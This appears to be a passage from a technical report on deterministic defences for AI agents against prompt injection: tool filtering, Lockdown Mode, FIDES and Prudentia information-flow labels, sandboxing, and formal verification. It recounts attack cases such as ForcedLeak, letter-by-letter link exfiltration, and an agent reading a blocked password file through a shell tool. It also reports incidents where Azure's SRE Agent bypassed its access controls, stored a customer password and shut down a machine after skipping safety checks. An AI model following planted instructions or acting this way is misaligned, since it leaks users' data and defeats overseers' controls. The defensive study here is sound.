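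Several of these designs depend on restricting an answer so much that it can't carry an attack, but it is hard to know how much restriction is enough. One proposal lets a coding agent see outside documentation only as a formal description, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025) wonders whether even that is safe, and suggests the name "run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance" as an example. It has 29 characters and alludes to a command that deletes files. Nobody has shown that this trick works, and allowing only a yes-or-no answer would rule it out.

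### Showing only the tools a step needs

An agent may summarise a file, run code and query company data in one session, so a fixed set of permissions will be too broad for most of what it does. O'Reilly recommends granting authority for one action at a time. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) presents a method for this that changes which tools the agent can see at each step. An agent that is only summarising an email does not need tools to send, forward or delete anything. If it has them while reading an attacker's message, safety depends on the model refusing to use them.

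Their filter relies on a written description of each tool, covering the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk and the authorisation it requires. Before each step, ordinary software searches for the route to the goal with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

The filter scores each action as 1 + λ × risk, where λ is the weight the operator gives to risk. Reading has a risk of 0, a reversible change 1, and an irreversible or externally visible action 4. At λ = 2, a single high-risk action scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the filter chooses a read-only route of up to eight steps over it. The filter then shows the agent only the next tools on the chosen route, and hides a risky tool until a trusted step has recorded the authorisation. For example, if the user wants to answer an email from Dana, the tool for sending email stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed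 the recipient. If no trusted step can supply the authorisation, the filter stops and requests outside help.

Iyer and Babu tested this on an artificial set of 100 tools for email, calendars and files. In 80 of the 182 tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent had authorisation to use it. They used three versions of a planted instruction for each of these 80 tasks, making 240 attacks. They first tested a worst-case program instead of a language model. The program followed a planted instruction whenever the necessary tool was visible to it.

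All the attacks succeeded when the agent could see every tool. The success rate fell to 75% when it saw only tools it could run at that moment, and to 25% when it saw only the next useful tool, regardless of risk. The full filter at λ = 2 stopped every attack, and the agent still completed every task. The rate also fell from 25% to zero with seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, which used about 17% more tokens on average. At λ = 0.5, however, the filter selected dangerous shortcuts and then kept them locked, so the agent failed half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool.

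The zero rate follows almost by definition, since an agent cannot call a tool that the software withholds. The 25% rate also reflects the test's design, because Iyer and Babu built a dangerous shortcut into 20 of the 80 tasks. The more informative result is that the filter did not obstruct legitimate work, although they have yet to try it on other researchers' tasks. When attackers could forge the authorisation, their success rate returned to 25%.

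The filter also does not control how the agent uses a tool once the tool is available. In the example with Dana, the agent gets the tool for sending email after reading her message. Instructions planted in that message could still cause the agent to email someone else, unless another rule fixes the address.

### Options for the office assistant

Suppose that the company mainly wants to keep outsiders from obtaining private information, and also wants to limit what planted instructions can make the assistant do. It could choose from these restrictions:

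| Restriction | Harm removed | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Allow email only to the manager, in plain text | Leaks by email to outsiders | Replies to clients and other colleagues |
| Remove web browsing and remote images | Leaks through web addresses | Online research and pictures in answers |
| Open only messages and files about Project X | Leaks of unrelated records | Answers that need other records |
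| Read only messages from verified colleagues | Instructions sent directly by outsiders | Summaries of clients' messages |
| Fix the tool calls and recipient before reading | Extra actions and changed recipients | Following up leads found in a message |
| Let the assistant write drafts but not send them | Email sent without the user | Automatic delivery |

The plain-text condition matters because choosing a safe recipient may not be enough. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain external images, so opening an email could send data to an attacker.

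For the Project X summary, the designer could close all three paths traced earlier by letting the assistant email only the manager and removing its access to the web and remote images. The user would lose nothing needed for the task. Restricting the assistant to Project X records would then limit the damage from any path the designer had missed, but a false progress figure could still reach the manager.

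An assistant that answers clients is harder to restrict, because it has to send email outside the company. Even if it can reply only to the sender, the sender may be the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that planted instructions could make such a reply carry sensitive data in invisible characters, which even a careful user might miss. The designer would do better to restrict the data, so that an assistant answering a client can open only the records that client may see.

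### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI made a similar choice in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that mainly removes ways for data to leave. It launched the setting for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends it for a small group of users with high security needs, such as executives at prominent organisations, and describes it as unnecessary for most people.

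Lockdown Mode turns off Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on the web, and Deep Research, which compiles long reports from online sources. ChatGPT also can't download files for analysis or retrieve images from the web, and users can't give code written in its Canvas editor access to the network. They can still upload files and generate images. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful.

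ChatGPT can still browse the web, but only through cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI has already stored. OpenAI allows this because no live request leaves the network it controls. If a planted instruction tells ChatGPT to open an address that contains a secret, the attacker's website never receives the request.

A less complete restriction on web addresses can still let data out. Willison describes an attack that Ayush Paul devised against Anthropic's Claude in 2026. Claude's browsing tool refused addresses that the model had made up, but it followed links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Paul could then read the name from the sequence of visits, and the attack also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following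 links on pages it has opened. Cached browsing would also defeat this attack, because the site's owner would see no visits.

Even with Lockdown Mode on, planted instructions can still arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file and cause a wrong answer. OpenAI also writes in its help page *Lockdown Mode* that the setting "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", and lists connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks.

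Apps are the most obvious gap. On personal accounts, the setting blocks live access to outside services and actions that change something in an app where these conflict with its protections. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that connectors using data already copied to OpenAI still work. In workspaces managed by an organisation, administrators decide which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI warns them against allowing changes that an attacker might see, even in a trusted app. For example, if ChatGPT can comment on a document that outsiders can open, a comment can reveal a secret to them. The setting also leaves network access unchanged in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

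Willison infers from the existence of Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against a determined data thief. That seems right, although the defaults include other protections, some of them against theft through web addresses. In effect, OpenAI offers deterministic blocks on particular routes for data theft to users who will accept reduced functionality, and less assurance to everyone else.

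### When an allowed destination is unsafe

Many restrictions depend on an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. In 2025 researchers at Noma Security found an attack, which they called ForcedLeak, that could steal customer data from Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, despite such a list. The attacker typed instructions into the description field of a web form that companies use for enquiries from potential customers (The Hacker News, 2025). The instructions stayed in the company's records until an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry. The agent then followed the hidden instructions as well as the employee's request, collected sensitive data, and sent it out in the web address of an image.

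To prevent this, Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains. One of those domains had expired and was for sale for as little as $5. Noma's researchers registered it and received the data on their own server. The software enforced the list correctly, but the list was out of date and included a domain Salesforce no longer had reason to trust. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, Noma said the theft "would have been impossible" without a way around the rule.

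Salesforce recovered the domain and, from September 2025, began checking the links that agents produce against a list of trusted addresses. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that customers' administrators have to add every outside domain their agents need. This blocks unlisted destinations, but each customer must now maintain its own list, and a domain on that list can expire in the same way.

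An approved domain can also be unsafe without having expired. Willison describes how researchers at Prompt Armor got files out of Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which by default could contact only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own service for developers. The agent followed planted instructions that contained the attacker's account key for that service, and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account.

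Google's Antigravity, a programming tool, had a similar weakness because its default list of approved domains included a site where anyone can create an address and read whatever is sent to it. Antigravity also blocked its file-reading tools from opening a file of passwords, but the model read the file with a general command-line tool. Removing a tool doesn't prevent an action that another tool still allows, and approving a domain lets the agent send data to anyone who can receive it there. Designers need to check for both problems before an agent goes into use, and again whenever its tools change or a domain comes up for renewal.

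## Enforcing the restriction outside the model

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to write the rule into the developer's instructions to the model, for example "Never send email outside the company." The model reads this rule in the same string of text as the emails it processes. The rule makes the model less likely to request a forbidden action, but nothing forces the model to obey it.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) argues that such instructions make known attacks less likely to succeed but don't make the next attack impossible. Training is usually stronger than a written instruction, but it is also probabilistic. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tests against adaptive attackers. Attacks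 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

Ordinary code can enforce the rule, because the application decides whether to make each tool call the model requests. Security engineers call this kind of checkpoint a reference monitor, an idea that Narisetty and colleagues trace to a 1972 report by J. P. Anderson. A reference monitor has to check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough to verify.

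A rule that allows email only to the manager is easy to check because the code only has to look at the recipient. Other useful rules depend on where information came from. For example, the assistant may send the manager Project X figures but not someone else's salary, and it should act on its user's request but not on a stranger's. To enforce these rules, the code has to track where everything the model reads came from.

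### Labels for secrecy and trust

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, enforces restrictions outside the model with information-flow labels. Each label records who may read a piece of data, to protect confidentiality, and whether its source is trusted, to protect integrity, meaning that outsiders cannot tamper with what the agent relies on. The user's request normally starts as trusted, while a public web page is untrusted. The software around the mail tool attaches the label to each email, so an attacker cannot change the label by what they write in the email.

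When a model writes something after reading several documents, nobody can be sure which of them influenced the output. FIDES therefore treats the output as influenced by all of them. The output counts as trusted only if every source was trusted, and a person may read it only if they may read every source.

Before each tool call, the application checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies, which Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call "trusted action" and "permitted flow":

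- Trusted action allows a call only if the model decided to make it on the basis of trusted data alone. The policy can also require particular details, such as the recipient of an email, to come from trusted data.
- Permitted flow allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient may already read that data.

Actions such as deleting a file or paying a bill must pass the trusted action check. For sending email, passing either check is normally enough. If only trusted data led to the request, FIDES lets the user email a private document to someone new, on the assumption that the user intended it. If untrusted text may have influenced the decision, the email can go only to people who already have access to its contents. An attacker might then cause an unwanted email, but could not use it to leak information. A designer who wants more protection can require both checks.

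### Hiding untrusted text from the main model

These policies would make most agents nearly useless if the model read everything directly. After it read one outside email, the whole conversation would count as untrusted, and the application would block every later action that required trust.

FIDES avoids much of this by hiding text in variables. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, the application stores the data and shows the main model only a name, such as "email_1". The model can use that name in a later request, and the application inserts the contents when it makes the call. If a user asks the agent to forward the three latest emails to a colleague, the main model can do so without reading them.

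Summarizing text requires a model that can read it. FIDES gives this job to a second model that has no tools, following the dual LLM pattern. The application puts the second model's answer in another variable, whose label combines the labels of everything used to produce the answer. The main model can then send the summary without reading it.

Sometimes the main model needs information about the hidden text before it can choose the next step. Suppose the user asks the agent to check for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The main model can send the second model a yes-or-no question about whether there is a request, and the software prevents any other answer. If the answer is yes, the main model has the second model extract the date, time and participants in a fixed format, then passes them to the calendar tool without seeing them.

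FIDES can record the format in the label, so a policy may let a yes-or-no answer influence an action when it would not let free text do so. An attacker could still cause a false "yes" and a bogus calendar entry, but one word is very unlikely to carry a new instruction. (Fixed-format answers can still leak information a little at a time.)

The main model may also read a variable in full. The conversation then takes on that variable's labels, and the application enforces the policies accordingly.

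### The office assistant, label by label

Suppose Ana asks the office assistant to summarise her recent emails about Project X and send the summary to Maya, her manager. The search finds a progress report that Ben sent to Ana and Maya, and the attacker's message, sent only to Ana. The mail tool treats the sender and recipients of each email as its permitted readers, and marks all email text as untrusted.

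| Data | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Yes | Anyone |
| Ben's report | No | Ana, Ben, Maya |
| The attacker's message | No | Ana, the attacker |
| The summary of both emails | No | Ana |

The readers of the summary are the people who appear in both sets, which mathematicians call the intersection:

{Ana, Ben, Maya} ∩ {Ana, the attacker} = {Ana}

The main model sees only variable names for the two emails. It calls the second model to summarise them, receives the name of a third variable that holds the summary, and requests that the application send the summary to Maya. The request fails the permitted flow check because Maya is not a permitted reader of the summary. It passes the trusted action check because the main model chose the tool and the recipient from Ana's request, without reading either email. This check also requires Maya's address to come from a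 trusted source, such as the company directory. The request only has to pass one check, so the application sends the summary.

The second model reads the attacker's instruction to send out the top email in the mailbox, but it has no tool for sending email. It also has no access to the top email unless the main model passes it along, so the worst it can do is write a bad summary.

Suppose the main model opens the attacker's message, acts on it, and reads the top email, a confidential note from the finance department. It then submits a request to the application to send the note to the attacker. The request fails the trusted action check because the conversation contains untrusted text, and it fails the permitted flow check because the attacker is not a permitted reader of the note. The application blocks the email or refers it to Ana for review, without having to recognise the attacker's message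 as an attack.

Opening the message also stops the main model from sending the summary to Maya as Ana asked, because that request fails both checks too. As soon as the agent reads anything untrusted, a cruder safeguard would withdraw every tool an attacker could misuse. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, under stated assumptions, this stops planted instructions from causing extra leaks, but the assistant could then never email the summary.

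The labels can also catch honest mistakes. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent answering a user's email. One colleague has sent the user a preview of the quarterly sales, and another, who is not supposed to know the figures yet, has written out of curiosity. An agent that has read both emails could easily put the figures in its reply to the second colleague. FIDES's rules prevent it from sending that reply without the user's approval, because that colleague did not receive the preview.

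### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. They paired each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment and used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model.

Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. Twenty succeeded against a probabilistic defence, which asked the model at the start to discard any tools it did not need. FIDES let 21 through with its policy checks off, because the main model could open a variable and follow any instructions in it. With the checks on, no attack succeeded. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was real. One of the Slack tests, for example, counts an attack as successful if the agent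 requests a tool, even if the application blocks the call.

An ordinary agent with the same policy checks also stopped every attack. The checks therefore provided the security, while the variables and the second model let the agent do more work under them. The difference is clearer with o1, a stronger reasoning model. These are the percentages of tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

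| Agent using o1 | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of the tasks without checks and 44% with them, while FIDES completed 61%. The loss was small in the workspace, where only 5% of tasks required the agent to choose its next step based on something it had read, and large in banking and Slack, where over 40% did. Many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The checks are supposed to block payments in that situation, because the software cannot distinguish a genuine bill from an attacker's.

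The perfect security score depended on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This was a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but a company cannot label its data this way because it does not know where attacks will come from.

AgentDojo has also become too easy. *APPA* (2026), a paper on a related system, reports that the strongest models now resist AgentDojo's standard attacks with no added defence. An attack success rate of zero on those attacks therefore no longer shows much about a safeguard.

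Narisetty and colleagues add that developers have mostly tested FIDES and similar systems against fixed sets of attacks. Twelve earlier defences also did well in such tests, but most of them failed over 90% of the time once attackers adapted. Those defences relied on the model or on detecting malicious text. But an attacker cannot get past FIDES's checks with more persuasive wording alone, and would need to exploit a wrong label, a bug, or an action that the policy allows.

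To see whether this makes a difference, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a related system that checks each tool call against a set of permissions. They used a small open model, and their adaptive attack tried to trick the language model that writes Progent's permissions. Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. *guardscope* (2026) calls this the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, although Progent's own developers had tried similar attacks. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, since it covers one hand-written attack, which may have been a poor one. Narisetty and colleagues also work for a company that builds security tools of this kind.

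### Measuring how often a person has to step in

In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues, from the research group behind FIDES, argued that earlier comparisons had overstated how much deterministic safeguards reduce an agent's usefulness. These comparisons counted the tasks a protected agent could complete when the application blocked every call that failed a check, then compared the result with that of an unprotected agent that could do anything without asking. In practice, many products ask a person to approve any action with serious consequences. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, can read files without asking but needs approval to use most other tools.

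If people have to approve such actions anyway, a policy check can save them work. An action that passes needs no approval on security grounds, so the application has to ask only about those that fail. Kolluri and colleagues introduced two measures of this benefit. The first, human-in-the-loop load, is the total number of approvals an agent needs in the tasks it completes. The second is the task completion rate with at most k approvals per task:

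TCR@k = tasks completed with k or fewer approvals ÷ all tasks

TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes by itself, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with no limit on how often it can ask. In these terms, earlier studies compared the TCR@0 of protected agents with the TCR@∞ of unprotected ones.

Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the model plans around the policies. In FIDES, the model is not given the policies, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and then be blocked from acting. Prudentia gives the model the policy for each tool and the current label of the conversation. Before opening a variable, the model is supposed to explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. The application still decides whether to allow each call, so a bad plan leads to delays or extra approval requests but does not weaken the checks.

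Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document, which changes the document's label from untrusted to trusted. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each needing an action that requires trust. If the user endorses the email before the agent reads it, the agent can do all ten after that single approval instead of asking the user to approve each action separately.

On AgentDojo with GPT-5, the agents compared as follows:

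| Agent using GPT-5 | Approvals needed | TCR@0 | TCR@∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Prudentia needed less than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES and completed slightly more tasks. Without approvals, it completed about as many tasks as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. The improvement depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia needed more approvals than FIDES (23.8 compared with 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without approvals. Prudentia also uses more computing. With GPT-4o, the average task cost about twice as much as with FIDES and four to ten times as much as with an ordinary agent with label checks, although it still cost less than seven cents.

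On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of tests, depending on the model and the website. Prudentia stopped every attack and needed no approvals. These tasks were easy for Prudentia because users only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading what anyone had written.

The argument about cost is convincing for a company that would otherwise ask a person to approve every important action. For a company willing to let an unprotected agent act without approval, the original comparison still applies, and the safeguard prevents some useful work. The saving is also smaller if people still review actions for other reasons. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that a policy check can replace approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a way to catch the model's mistakes.

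If a user endorses the ten-item list without noticing a planted instruction in it, the instruction becomes trusted and the trusted action check will no longer stop it. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people reject harmful requests, but most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did not. Asking users less often may help them pay attention, but each endorsement then covers more actions.

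### Restricting the agent's surroundings

FIDES checks each tool request. If a tool runs any code the model writes, a single request may read files, contact websites and change settings. The application cannot determine all of this from the request, so something must also control what the code can access while it runs.

Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, is in this position. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026), Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe what the team learned from running it for a year. They write that limited permissions and human approval help, but that an agent has to act by itself to be much use. They assume that it will eventually do the wrong thing, and they summarise their approach as "The environment is the policy."

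Four incidents, none involving an attacker, led them to this view. When the agent's login expired, it got a new one in a way that bypassed the software meant to control its access. It sent a test image to an outside website because it had no tool for reading the image's text. It found a customer's password in some files and saved it in its long-term memory, with a note never to use it. It also shut down a virtual machine (a simulated computer) after completing only three of the five required safety checks, because the logging service had failed and a similar shutdown had been safe before.

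The original design ran the controlling software on the same machine as the code the agent wrote. The agent could therefore read the software meant to restrict it, and might have been able to change or bypass that software. This design fails Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor resist tampering, however good the monitor's rules are.

Mehta and Agarwal describe four changes. The agent's code now runs in its own small virtual machine, where it can do almost anything. The controlling software runs elsewhere and blocks outside connections by default. The agent can still try to send an image to an unapproved website, but the connection fails.

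Next, the team removed login credentials from the virtual machine. When a program there needs to log in to a service, it receives a placeholder that is useless by itself. A proxy outside the machine checks that the request matches the tool call, destination and operation for which the team's software issued the placeholder, then replaces the placeholder with a real credential. Each placeholder works only once, so stealing one gains an attacker very little.

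Microsoft's *Security overview* of the product claims that this kind of design makes credential theft "structurally impossible". That can be true only of credentials the system manages. Mehta and Agarwal explain that a password may also appear as ordinary text in a file or log the agent is allowed to read, as happened in the third incident. The team is testing a filter that removes such secrets before they reach the model, but it will work only for those it can detect.

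The other two changes concern which actions the agent may take, and for whom. The agent can currently read without approval, needs approval to change anything, and cannot delete. The team is building a separate guard that would allow low-risk changes after assessing the action, its target and the evidence for it. Because the guard has to assess risk, it will probably be less reliable than blocking a connection. The agent's tools, memory and credentials also depend on who is asking, so an employee with few permissions cannot use the agent to act with someone else's.

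The article presents this as an alternative to restricting the agent, but in this report's terms it restricts the agent's authority. The agent keeps its ability and can act freely inside the virtual machine, while other software limits what it can affect outside. Enforcing the limit there seems better than relying on the agent's instructions or its own machine. But the article is the team's own account and gives no figures for how often things went wrong before and after the changes. It also reports gaps that the team has since closed, including one that let the agent take a blocked action through another channel, skipping the check.

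### What the guarantee leaves out

All of these guarantees assume that the enforcing code is correct. FIDES's guarantee also depends on accurate labels. If a user pastes text from a stranger's website into a request, the system will normally treat the text as the user's own. An email's readers may also be hard to determine, because someone may have shared it with people not on the address line. FIDES is now an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. By default, the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would be safer but would block more legitimate work until developers had labelled their tools.

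The tools have to be trustworthy. FIDES and Prudentia assume that a tool behaves as described and that its description contains no hidden instructions. A malicious mail tool could send its maker a copy of every message after the application had approved the call. Mehta and Agarwal found that an outside tool server could change its tools' behaviour after the team had approved it, and that the standard protocol for connecting such tools could not detect the change.

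Planted text can still mislead people. One AgentDojo attack tries to make the agent tell its user that a particular place is "incredibly gorgeous and worth a visit". FIDES does not prevent this, and Costa and colleagues exclude such cases from their count of successful attacks because the agent takes no forbidden action and reveals no secret. They note that the application could block such text or show the user that it came from an untrusted source.

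False data can also affect actions. In the AgentDojo tests, the trusted action check covered how the agent had chosen a tool but not the labels on the details it passed to the tool. An agent asked by its user to pay a bill could therefore take a false account number from a variable, and the application would allow the payment. Requiring a trusted account number would prevent this, but the agent would then need help to pay a new supplier from an emailed invoice.

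*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. CaMeL, another system that tracks where data comes from, let 23.1% of them through with its normal policies. It stopped them all with strict policies, which also track how untrusted data influences the agent's choice of steps. According to the paper, writing complete policies is much harder in real applications than in a benchmark.

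Finally, the labels do not detect a model's mistakes on trusted data. If the company directory lists two people called Maya and the assistant picks the wrong one, the request passes the trusted action check because no untrusted text influenced it. The Azure agent likewise had permission to shut down virtual machines, and no attacker had misled it when it skipped the last two safety checks.

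## Proving that the restriction holds, and what the proof assumes

Code that enforces a restriction may have a bug that lets a forbidden action through, and testers may miss it. For a small enough program, engineers can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that no input will make the program break the rule.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, illustrate the difference with a line of C code:

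`if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`

Suppose a tester tries x = 4 and y = 2, then x = 8 and y = 16. Together these tests run every part of the line, and both pass. But the program divides by zero if x is −1 and y is 0, or if x is 0 and y is −1. To prove the line safe, an engineer would have to show, among other things, that y is never zero when x is smaller than y. This is false, so the proof fails and exposes the bug without anyone having to guess an input that triggers it.

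A proof starts from an exact specification of the program and a mathematical model of how the programming language works. Engineers write the proof with a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Coq or Lean, whose checker accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. The proof may run to hundreds of thousands of lines, but nobody has to read them all if the checker is sound. People still need to read the specification and know the trusted computing base, which is the hardware and software that the guarantee assumes to be correct.

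### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can defeat the protections that all other software relies on. A microkernel such as seL4 keeps this privileged code to a minimum and leaves jobs such as running device drivers to ordinary programs. In seL4, a program's authority comes from unforgeable tickets called capabilities.

The version of the kernel that Klein and colleagues verified had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. They described its behaviour at three levels of detail. When the kernel chooses what to run next, for example, the abstract specification lets it pick any task that is ready. The executable specification narrows this to a rule based on priorities and turns, and the C code carries out the rule efficiently. They proved that the C code does only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable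 specification allows only what the abstract one does.

The proof covers anything a program running on the kernel might do, even if the program is malicious. An adaptive attacker who controls such a program therefore cannot make the kernel violate its specification by trying new inputs, unless one of the proof's assumptions is false.

Later proofs show that, in some configurations, the seL4 kernel prevents programs from changing data, learning information or interfering with other programs' resources without authorisation. An engineer could therefore run an agent's code in one compartment and the software that checks its requests in another. The agent's code could then not tamper with the checks, as it could in the original design of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. The engineer still has to set the permissions correctly, because the proofs rule out only unauthorised changes, and seL4 will let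 the agent change the checking software if it has permission to do so.

Designing and writing the kernel took about 30 person-months. The proof is about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. Nine of those person-years went into general tools and methods, and Klein and colleagues estimated that a proof for a similar kernel would take about six. When they compared the C code with the executable specification, they found 160 bugs, of which testing and other methods had caught only 16. Many of the 160 could have crashed the kernel or created security vulnerabilities.

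Changing verified code can also take a lot of work. One new function took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke properties that much of the proof relied on. This is a good reason to put a restriction in a small program that rarely changes.

seL4's developers report no functional correctness defects in the verified code since they completed the proof in 2009, after more than 15 years of testing and use. The Space Shuttle's programmers could only infer from their past errors how many remained. The seL4 team has a mathematical reason to expect none, but its program is about a fiftieth of the size.

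### What the seL4 proof assumes

The developers publish their assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. These are the most important:

| Assumption | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as the model predicts | Faulty chips, tampering, or a cosmic ray that changes memory |
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on ARM processors, which handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware |
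| The boot code is correct | About 1,200 lines that load the kernel and prepare its initial state |
| Devices with direct memory access behave properly | A device, such as a network card, that writes to memory without going through the processor and overwrites the kernel |
| The model includes every way that information can flow | Timing channels, in which one program reveals a secret to another through how long something takes |

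The developers know that the last assumption is false. It affects only the proof of confidentiality, which covers the storage channels inside the kernel but not timing. Anyone who uses seL4 to keep an agent from leaking secrets therefore needs some other protection against timing channels.

Engineers can sometimes remove an assumption. Klein and colleagues originally had to trust the compiler, which translates C into processor instructions. For some processors, automatic tools now prove that the compiler's output matches the C code.

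These assumptions give attackers much less to examine than the whole kernel would, but they do contain errors. The developers have found small defects in every category of unverified code, including the boot code. They run hundreds of tests on each change to the kernel, including some on verified code to check that the specification describes what they wanted.

### Errors outside the verified code

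kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment from April 2026. Its subject was lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

The blogger removed the proofs and documentation to hide that the code was verified, and told a Claude agent to look for vulnerabilities. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, which tested the program 105,823,818 times. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs elsewhere.

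The first bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archive headers, and nobody had proved anything about that code. If the header of a 156-byte file gave the size of its contents as several exabytes, lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The standard unzip program avoids this by checking the size in the header against the size of the file.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. On a 64-bit computer, such a sum starts again from zero when it reaches 2⁶⁴. If a file claimed a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the calculation was:

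(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23

The runtime reserved only 23 bytes, so the program could write far more data than would fit. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 released until then. Proofs about lean-zip could not have revealed it, because they assume the runtime is correct.

A theorem can also be weaker than it looks. The one above would hold for a program that returned every file unchanged, so by itself it does not show that lean-zip compresses anything. (Other proofs cover its compression method.)

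Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, each of which coordinates several servers that hold copies of the same data. In more than eight months of study, they found 16 bugs through code review and testing: 11 in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and disk, three in the verification tools and two in specifications. They found none in the verified protocols, although they looked for them specifically.

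The mistakes in the connecting layer were often simple. One server crashed when a network read returned only part of a request, because its code treated every read as complete. Another bug let a client hide a second command inside the name of a piece of data, much like SQL injection. One bug in the verification tools could make them accept an incorrect program.

Most of these bugs were in a few hundred lines of code where verified and unverified parts met. The team built a tool to test those areas, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the study and the lean-zip experiment both suggest that testers should concentrate on the places where a proof's coverage ends.

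### Errors in the proof checker

The checker may have bugs too. In Lean, a component called the kernel, unrelated to an operating system's kernel, decides whether a proof is valid. A bug fixed on 22 July let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement as a theorem, even a false one (Lean, 2026). Patrick Hulin found it with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, so the bug did not affect Lean's recommended method for checking proofs from untrusted sources, which uses a tool called comparator.

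Six days later, Lean's developers fixed another kernel bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that let a false proof pass even comparator. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but it had a different one. Kumar showed that a single false proof could pass both checkers by exploiting both bugs.

Lean's developers advised people who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well, and said they would invest in more independent checkers. Using several checkers is defence in depth within verification. Each additional checker makes an attack harder if its bugs differ from those of the others, because the attacker needs one false proof that gets past all of them.

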